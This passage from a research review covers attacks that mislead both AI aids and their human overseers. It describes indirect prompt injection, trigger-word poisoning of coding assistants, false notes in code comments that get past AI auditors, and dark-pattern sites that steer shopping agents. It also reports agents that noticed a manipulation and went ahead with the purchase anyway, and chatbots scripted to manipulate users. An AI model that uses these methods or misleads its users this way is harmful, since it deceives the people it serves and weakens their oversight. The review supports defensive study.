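The researchers also replayed the games to several language models, giving each the players' answers, their past results and the chat, and asking it to divide the points. Every model scored significantly less in the attacked rounds. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams overall, but it and another model built for step-by-step reasoning lost the most under attack, largely because they had been doing better beforehand. An AI supervisor that relies on the assistant's track record can make the same mistake as the people it is supposed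 to protect.

### When the experimenter already controls the aid

A sceptic could object that each of these studies tests an attack on a single target. The experimenters wrote the misleading summary, chose the wrong answer or gave the chatbot its hidden aim themselves, without breaking into an AI system, and then measured the effect on people. In the four-condition design, the misled participants all belong in the cell where only the aid is under attack.

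The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the studies irrelevant, because they test the second step of a relayed deception. Let a be the chance that an attacker manages to corrupt the aid (the first step), m the share of operators who make the harmful choice with a corrupted aid, and b the share who would make it anyway with an honest one. The attack then adds

a × (m − b)

harmful choices per decision. Sabour and colleagues provide estimates of m and b for hypothetical purchases, 0.614 and 0.283, so m − b is about 0.33. If an outsider could corrupt one conversation in ten (an invented figure), the attack would add about 3.3 harmful choices per hundred. Without an estimate of a, the experiment shows only that the total can't exceed about 33 per hundred for people and choices like these.

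The other studies contribute less to this calculation. *Learning to Lie* measured decisions that affected the score, but compared them with a projected baseline. Danry and colleagues measured beliefs, and Fan and colleagues measured trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked about a decision to deploy a model, which comes before any individual case, though a wrong decision would affect every later case.

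The two steps may also depend on each other. Sabour's chatbot had detailed instructions, a scoring system and the user's personality profile, and it kept to its aim for ten turns. An outside attacker who can only insert a false sentence into a document may get one wrong answer and no sustained campaign, in which case m would be lower. But the attacker might not need a campaign. GPT-3 and Llama wrote misleading arguments when researchers told them only which answer to defend. A model working from a false premise could do much the same without any instruction to deceive, giving the operator a fluent argument for the attacker's conclusion.

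Some attackers can skip the first step. A company that runs a shopping assistant writes the assistant's instructions, so *a* is 1 if the company decides to mislead its customers. Sabour and colleagues have this kind of commercial manipulation in mind. For other attackers, estimating *a* requires experiments in which outsiders try to corrupt a working assistant, for instance through a web page or email it reads.

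## Assistants and agents given manipulative material, 2024 to 2026

Many AI assistants now search the web, open files, read email and run other programs. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can add material that the assistant may read, and the assistant may pass some of it on to the user as advice.

The best-known way to exploit this is *indirect prompt injection*. A language model receives its user's request and the material it looks up as one continuous text. Developers train models to follow the request and treat the rest as information, but models do not always keep the two separate. An attacker can therefore write instructions into a web page or document, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker never types into the chat. The concealed requests for favourable reviews in scientific preprints were attempts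 at indirect prompt injection.

This is relayed deception, because the user normally sees only the assistant's answer, which looks like any other. The attacker doesn't always have to give instructions. A false statement in a tool's report can mislead a model even if the model treats it only as information, and a website's layout can steer an agent clicking through it. In *AI Agent Traps*, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues expect attackers to turn compromised agents against their human supervisors, for example by exploiting automation bias or wearing the supervisors down with requests for approval. They consider this largely unexplored.

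### Coding assistants with poisoned suggestions

An outsider can also influence an assistant before anyone uses it. Coding assistants learn from public code, so an attacker can publish many examples containing the same security flaw, a technique called poisoning. If the examples also share a particular word or phrase, the assistant can learn to suggest the flaw only when a programmer's request contains that word or phrase. It otherwise works normally, which makes the tampering hard to discover.

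*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether programmers would catch such suggestions. The researchers poisoned CodeGen, an openly available model, and built it into a popular code editor. They recruited thirty professional developers with an average of ten years' experience, twelve of whom worked mainly in cybersecurity, and did not tell them the tool was poisoned. The developers completed three tasks: encrypting social security numbers, searching a student database and looking up a website's IP address.

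Ten developers had a generator that wrote whole passages of code from an English description, ten had a completion tool that suggested how to continue the code they were typing, and ten had no AI tool. The table shows how many in each group had each flaw in their finished code, with the number who got it from a poisoned suggestion in brackets.

| Flaw in the finished code | Generator | Completion tool | No AI tool |
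|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed encryption key** | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| **Weak encryption method** | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| **Outsiders can insert database commands** | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| **Outsiders can insert system commands** | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers with the generator accepted poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases, and those with the completion tool in 30% to 40%. But accepting a poisoned suggestion did not necessarily cause harm. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the database flaw themselves (last column), so the poisoned generator made no measurable difference on that task.

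The generator probably made developers more likely to use the weak encryption method. Eight of ten developers with the generator used it, compared with one of the nine who completed the task without a tool, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006). The evidence is weaker for system commands, where the counts were seven of ten with the generator and two of ten without a tool (p ≈ 0.07).

No group had an unpoisoned generator, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of using a generator at all. Unpoisoned generators also suggest insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite a test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot were vulnerable without any attack. A developer with an unpoisoned generator might therefore have done worse than one with no tool, in which case the harm from poisoning would be smaller than it appears in the table.

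The developers mostly checked whether the code worked, and it did. Four of the ten with the generator had little confidence that they understood their own code. Being a security specialist didn't reliably help, although each group had only four specialists. Several participants said they had concentrated on getting the program to run in the time available. One specialist had chosen a secure encryption method but accepted the tool's insecure one while trying to fix an unrelated error.

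Most developers with the completion tool began by searching the web and copying an example. When they pasted in a complete passage, there was nothing left for the tool to complete, and when they typed one out, they already knew what they wanted to write. Having another source protected them, although they had not chosen it for safety.

Trust also did not match reliance. In a survey by Oh and colleagues, 238 people, mostly computer science students, trusted completion tools more than generators. In the laboratory, developers relied more on the generator. The survey and the experiment involved different people, but a company that protected only the tools its staff said they trusted could easily leave the one they relied on more unprotected.

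### Code auditors that defer to their tools

A company might ask another language model to audit the code before release. Auditing models often receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Like a human operator, such a model has to decide how far to rely on an automated aid.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how a model judges code when the notes it is given are wrong. They took real functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from a public collection that pairs each vulnerable version with its repaired one. The model had to say whether a function was vulnerable or safe. Some of the notes were true. Others gave a *false assurance* that a missing safety check was present, or a *false alarm* that an existing check was missing. The model could disprove either kind of false note by reading the function. The whole project covered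 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

False assurances did much more damage than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. But false alarms improved its performance on repaired functions, 79% of which it correctly called safe, compared with 67% when given true notes. Its answers suggest that false alarms helped by prompting it to check the code. It typically went to the line in question, found the supposedly missing check and cleared the function. After a false assurance, it often repeated the claim and moved on.

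Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance and tested seven models they had not used before. They measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

asymmetry = shift caused by false assurances − shift caused by false alarms

False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 percentage points. False alarms also moved verdicts towards "safe", by 6 points, which counts as a negative shift because it is the opposite of what they claimed. The average asymmetry was 16 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). Four of the seven models detected significantly fewer real flaws when given false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

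The size of the effect was less consistent than its direction. On a fresh set of functions, deepseek-chat lost only 6 points, which could be chance, while another model that had seemed unaffected lost 11. One model labeled nearly everything vulnerable, and neither kind of false note affected it much.

False assurances may be harder to disprove than false alarms, because the model has to establish that a check is absent. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to verify the notes, and it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But during ordinary audits, it disputed a false alarm in at least 80% of its answers and a false assurance in at least 28%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from whether the model checks the notes. Some may still come from difficulty, since the model rejected every false alarm for 48 of 57 functions but every false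 assurance for only 36. Similarly, the radiologists who looked for edited CT scans found removed tumours harder to spot than added ones.

If checking is the main problem, showing the auditor the results of a separate check should help. Doing so raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

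No people took part in these audits, and the researchers wrote the false notes themselves. A real attacker would have to tamper with the analyser or put a false report where the model would read it. Liu and Gao cite earlier work in which attackers used false reports in code comments to get past AI auditors. A programmer who read the auditor's verdict might think the analyser and the model had independently found the code safe, when the model had only repeated the false report.

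### Sixteen manipulative websites

In the coding studies, the attack reached only the AI, but a website can mislead an AI agent and the person watching it at the same time. *Dark patterns* are interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a countdown that creates false urgency. Companies designed them for people, but an agent that shops on someone's behalf sees the same pages. These pages needn't contain any instructions for the agent, so a filter for prompt injection could miss them.

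For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. They first tested six AI agents. Four used general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), which other software connected to a web browser. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were commercial products designed to operate a computer.

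The agents often avoided a dark pattern without showing that they had recognised it. None of them explicitly identified the manipulation on more than six of the 16 sites. GPT-4o, for example, avoided a product with an emotional sales message because it took the first item at a reasonable price. This approach would have failed if the manipulated product had been listed first.

Agents that noticed manipulation didn't always act on it either. All four agents based on general-purpose models left the pre-ticked consent box ticked, although two of them mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 also noted a duplicate item that the site had slipped into the shopping cart, but still went ahead with the purchase. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' focus on finishing the assigned task. The explanation fits the behaviour, but, as they acknowledge, an agent's written reasoning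 may not reflect what produced its actions.

Operator did best, avoiding the dark pattern on 11 sites and stopping to ask the user on the other five. The researchers chose it for the second phase so that people would not simply be correcting an obviously weak agent.

### People working alone and people supervising

Twenty-two people took part in the second phase. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, and the researchers varied the order. Participants supervised by watching a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and the website in another. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task. They used invented personal details and did not know the study was about dark patterns.

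Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising. They avoided it more often when supervising in ten designs, equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, counting the four ties as improvements. In those four, everybody avoided the manipulation in both conditions, so supervision could not have helped.

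The table separates the five designs on which Operator had stopped to ask the user in the first phase:

| Design | What the site did | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad default** | Ticked a consent box in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| **Trick question** | Worded a consent box confusingly | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| **Forced disclosure** | Made subscribers share personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
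| **Hidden information** | Put a data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| **Forced registration** | Demanded an account before a comment | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| **Average of the other 11** | | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Nearly half of the overall improvement came from the 11 designs in the last row, which Operator had avoided without help. If the recordings showed the same behaviour as the first phase, a supervisor could succeed on these by letting the video play. One participant who disagreed with the agent relied on a popularity cue and did worse as a result. The high rates in this row therefore mainly show that Operator handled these sites well, and provide little evidence about human oversight.

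The five remaining designs are more informative, but only 10 to 12 people faced each one in each condition. The percentages imply that 4 of 12 people working alone avoided the bad default, compared with 8 of 10 when supervising. This is the only one of the 16 differences that would be statistically significant by the usual test (p ≈ 0.04), and it would not remain so after correcting for 16 comparisons. The fall for forced registration, from 4 of 10 to 3 of 12, could easily be due to chance. The pattern across all the designs favours supervision, but the figures for individual designs are too imprecise to rank them.

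### Avoiding manipulation by stopping the task

Much of the protection seems to have come from participants' caution. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a manipulation without identifying it.

Operator's habit of stopping to ask is useful when an agent is about to share someone's personal data, but it also makes the two conditions hard to compare. People working alone had to notice the ticked consent box and untick it. Supervisors watched a recording and could not change the page, so they could object to Operator's actions only by skipping the task. Supervisors therefore had an easier way to avoid the bad default, and Operator's questions may have drawn their attention to that default.

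For forced disclosure, hidden information and forced registration, skipping the task was the only way to succeed in either condition. A supervisor who rejected every run would have scored 100% on these designs without completing any of the user's tasks. Skipping had no penalty in the experiment, but a user at home would have to do the task personally or go without, and might become less willing to stop the agent after missing out on a few purchases or subscriptions. A fuller test would record how many tasks people completed safely as well as how many manipulations they avoided.

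Some of the failures are also debatable. Participants asked to comment on a video failed if they created an account when told to register, but one participant pointed out that some websites do require an account for posting. Those who registered may have been following a familiar routine, or may have reasonably decided that a comment was worth an account, especially under an invented name. Either way, supervision is unlikely to help much when the supervisor considers the request normal.

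### Attentional tunneling

Tang and colleagues also argue that supervision created a new weakness, which they call *attentional tunneling*. Participants concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the site. They reported noticing no deceptive design after 66% of the supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone.

That difference is weak evidence. Each condition produced 176 answers, and even if they were all independent, a gap of seven points or more would arise by chance about 17% of the time. There may also have been less to notice, because Operator had avoided many of the manipulations.

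The interviews provide better evidence. Four participants admitted that they had looked only at the item the agent selected and had overlooked the manipulative messages on other products. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. This did little harm if the agent had already avoided the manipulated product, but it made a bad choice by the agent harder to notice. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the site and decided against them because they might be too small. The avoidance score doesn't capture mistakes like this, because a person can avoid the manipulation and still buy the wrong product.

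The display made checking harder. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the website, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product and asked the interviewer whether that was right. These accounts identify a plausible problem, but they don't measure how often it changed a decision.

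The two readings are compatible because supervisors could be less aware of the site and still avoid more manipulation, as long as the agent behaved well or stopped at the right moments. Their narrow attention would be dangerous if the agent accepted a bad default and carried on without asking. The experiment can't show how dangerous this would be, because participants supervised only the agent that was hardest to mislead. Repeating it with recordings of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 leaving the box ticked would test whether people catch an agent's mistake when nothing prompts them to look.

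This is nevertheless one of the few experiments in which the person and the AI faced the same manipulation and the person could see what the AI did. It therefore comes close to testing an attack on both. It did not include versions of the sites without dark patterns, so it can't show whether manipulating both did more damage than would be expected from the effects on each alone.

### Newer agents

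Tang and colleagues tested only systems from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have superseded GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as well as the versions of Operator and Claude Computer Use in the study. CodeGen, the model in the coding experiment, is older still. The individual successes and failures are therefore not a reliable guide to how current agents behave. Liu and Gao used much more recent models and still found excessive deference to tools, although they ran most of these models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

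The human results may hold for longer than the agent results, since people's habits change more slowly than software. But more reliable agents could encourage learned carelessness in their supervisors. Participants in this experiment supervised only eight short tasks, and they readily stopped the agent when something looked odd. They might do so less readily after months of uneventful use.

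## Measures that protect the pair, and what the law requires

The right defence depends on how the attack reaches the pair. People who supervised OpenAI's Operator could protect themselves by stopping it when something looked odd. That helps less against a good forged scan, which may show no visible signs of tampering, so a radiologist with no other evidence gains little by pausing over it.

### Signed images and trusted sensors

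The surest protection against shared-input deception is to stop the false input before it reaches the operator or the aid. A digital signature can do this for a CT scan. The scanner reduces each finished file to a short code, which would change if anyone altered a single pixel, and signs the code with a secret key. The radiologist's workstation recalculates the code and checks it against the signature. Malware on the hospital network could still add a tumour, but without the key it couldn't produce a valid signature for the altered file.

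This check works however realistic the forgery is. It also shouldn't make people doubt genuine scans, whereas people who look for forgeries by eye often reject real ones.

A valid signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If the pressure sensors at Natanz had signed their readings, Stuxnet's 21-second recording of those readings would have passed the check too, unless each signature also covered the time of the reading. A recalibrated sensor would have signed false pressures. The chip in a modern passport carries the issuing country's signature, and a morphed photograph passes that check because the passport office signed it. The safeguard has to come before the signing, when a trusted attendant takes the photograph.

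Signatures help even less when the attacker is entitled to supply the material, such as a shop running its own manipulative website. In the two-channel example of the edited invoice and the phone call, the clerk could call the supplier on a number from an old contract, which would expose the caller and probably the invoice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Relayed deception leaves the operator's own evidence intact, so an operator who studies it before seeing the aid's answer may notice a conflict between the two. Withholding the answer until then is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept advice.

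Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In one forcing design, participants answered before they saw the advice. In another they had to click to see it, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds. The table compares these designs with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, and with having no AI:

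| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI, when it was wrong** | | 64% | 48% |
| **Right ingredient, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people think but doesn't show that having them decide first works better than the other two designs.

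Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. On these rough figures, forcing is worthwhile only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong, or if the cases with wrong advice are unusually important. An attacker will probably choose important cases, so forcing may be worthwhile for a few high-stakes decisions even if it isn't for routine ones. Buçinca and colleagues also suggest using it selectively.

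Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also handled wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so an employer who chose a system by user satisfaction might choose one that protects less well against wrong advice.

The benefit may also vary between people. Forcing reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57% among participants who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing helps the first group more, but drops of 20 and 13 points are too similar to establish that.

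Newer studies confirm that wrong AI feedback can still lead operators to abandon a correct answer they have already given. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreted X-rays and then saw an AI system's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

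*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed an image before seeing the AI's answer. After seeing it, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so wrong advice can explain only the other 13. However, the study's counts imply that the clinician was initially right and the AI wrong in only 41 to 46 assessments, so clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis in about 30% of these (13 cases). These figures don't show how the same clinicians would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

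### Forcing questions and live warnings

Other designs let people see the AI's work but make them answer questions about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

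People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result doesn't establish that either exercise helped. The adjusted analysis makes the result harder to interpret. It ranks the assumptions group lowest for accuracy, although the raw results rank it highest, and it also reverses the ranking of tasks with and without errors. The researchers may therefore have coded accuracy the wrong way round.

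An experiment from August 2026 came closer to a real attack. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot instructed to manipulate them at ten points. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate AI model monitored the conversation, and for some participants an animated dog barked when the model detected manipulation.

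People with no protection went along with 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, and those who got the barking dog went along with 53.7%. Another group, who also had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, went along with 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. With only 30 people in each group, a modest effect of the written reply could easily have gone undetected, but these results don't support adding one.

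Not all of the remaining 53.7% is harm, because some participants would probably have accepted the same suggestions from an honest chatbot. The chatbot followed a fixed script and did not try to get past the monitor.

### When explanations help

An explanation can protect the operator if it makes the answer easy to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, a line drawn through a maze is easy to check, but a radiologist who reads a paragraph arguing that a shadow on a scan is harmless still has to examine the scan.

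When checking is difficult, people may take the explanation as a sign that the aid is competent and accept its answer more readily. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced a model, can have this effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that a plausible heatmap neither proves that the model reasoned well nor prevents over-reliance.

An attacker who controls the aid's output can choose the kind of explanation that is hardest to check. In Danry's experiment, deceptive explanations made false headlines more believable than a label alone did. Explanations therefore protect better against an uncompromised aid's mistakes than against a compromised aid, unless the operator can check them using a source the attacker can't change.

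### Second opinions that share a weakness

How much a second reviewer helps depends on why the first one failed. Suppose an attacker forges 100 scans and a radiologist misses 20 of them. If a second radiologist independently missed 20%, four would get past both. But if 15 of those 20 look genuine to every radiologist, the second will catch nearly all of the other five and miss the same 15, as would ten more radiologists. Rescanning the patients would expose those forgeries, provided the attacker couldn't alter the new scans too.

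A second AI model may add even less. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks with very different designs tended to fail on the same pictures. Adversarial examples made for one model also often work on others. Two models from different companies may have learned from much the same data, and if so, the second is not an independent check on the first.

Reviewers also lose their independence if they see each other's answers. The code auditors in Liu and Gao's experiments often repeated a tool's false assurance instead of checking the code. The operator can also influence the aid. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a clinician who mentions a provisional diagnosis may lead a language model to agree, then take its answer as confirmation. It proposes that the clinician and the model each record a judgement before sharing anything,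 but the study did not test this.

If a scan is forged, having the radiologist decide before seeing the software's output may backfire, because the software's agreement can make the radiologist more confident in the wrong diagnosis. A second source needs its own data to be useful, as with a fingerprint check at a border or an engineer listening to the centrifuges.

### Limits on referrals and alerts

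An organisation can resist attacks on attention by limiting how many cases its software refers to each person. It then has to decide what happens to cases above the limit. If the software handles them alone, an attacker can fill the queue and then submit the case they want to keep from human review. If the cases wait for a person, the attacker causes a delay but no wrong decision, which is usually safer at a border than in an emergency department.

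A sudden rise in referrals can also warn of an attack. In the earlier example, passport gates handled 1,000 travellers an hour and referred about 50 of them. If referrals were independent, the hourly count would rarely vary by more than 14 by chance, so a jump to 100 would be obvious. An attacker who added only 10 an hour would be hard to notice at first, but after eight hours the total would be about 480 instead of 400, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. Real traffic is less regular, so small attacks would take longer to detect.

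Warnings use up attention too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people disregarded warnings more when the warnings interrupted another task, and got used to warnings they saw repeatedly.

An attack that exploits trust needs a different response, because the operator has stopped checking the aid after a long run of good advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice. This fits the older finding that trainees checked an aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail.

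### Which measures have faced an attacker

| Measure | Attack it addresses | Most demanding test found |
|---|---|---|
| **Protected inputs** | Shared-input deception | Mathematical proof and simulated attacks on power grids |
| **Warnings about forgeries** | Shared-input deception | Deliberate forgeries, shown to people without the aid's answer |
| **Deciding first** | Relayed deception | Planted errors, with no attacker |
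| **Live warnings** | Relayed deception | A chatbot with scripted manipulation |
| **A second person at the same screen** | Relayed deception | Planted errors in a flight simulation |
| **Limits on referrals** | Attack on attention | None |

The power-grid proof covers any attacker who can't alter the protected meters. None of the other tests used an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Such an attacker could make a defence much less effective, since retouching the pictures removed most of the benefit of training people to spot passport morphs. Similarly, an attacker who learns that radiologists decide before seeing the software's answer has a reason to forge the scan instead.

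### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many decision aids used in medicine, employment and border control. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers (the companies that supply these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

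Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since telling Skitka's students to verify the aid's directives made no difference. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, the hospital, not the software company, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in a day.

Article 14's one rule about second opinions covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not require the two people to use different evidence, so both could check the match against the same false photograph.

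*Article 15*, also in the European Commission's text, covers the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with unintended errors and changes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital replacing its X-ray machine, which can change the images a model receives. The cybersecurity rules require measures, where appropriate, against attackers who poison training data or use adversarial examples. Article 15 mentions people as a possible source of errors in the system, but not as targets of an attack that also targets the system.

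None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the wording of either article. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or border control.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, which includes many medical devices.

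Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A mammography aid that a private clinic buys in 2027 might therefore never have to meet Articles 14 and 15.

The amendments also let some systems satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity rules by meeting conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law. Employers must already support AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, but mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

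Neither article expressly requires anyone to test the operator and the aid together under attack. A provider could test the model against adversarial examples for Article 15, show that users can override it for Article 14, and never find out whether users do override it when an attack succeeds. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if it fails whenever the aid does, but the text is open to other readings.

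Technical standards could settle the matter, since a system that follows the official ones counts as complying with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's timeline of the *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. The others for high-risk systems were still in development, so they could include a joint test of the operator and the aid.

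### Military systems that recommend targets

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whereas this software only advises the people who authorise the use of force.

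The usual justification for treating them differently is that a person still decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that the software has already shaped the decision by then, and that commanders may have little time to verify its recommendations. They list adversarial attacks, such as false sensor data, and automation bias as separate risks, but an enemy who falsified the data could exploit both at once.

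The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which covered combat and non-combat uses, are also relevant. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that a 2026 defence law provides for a standard framework for assessing AI models. But such assessments would not necessarily test the commanders who use the models.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. That should help when the software misreads accurate data. But if the enemy has falsified the sensor data, reviewers who rely on that data will see the same false target, so at least one reviewer needs a source the enemy hasn't tampered with.
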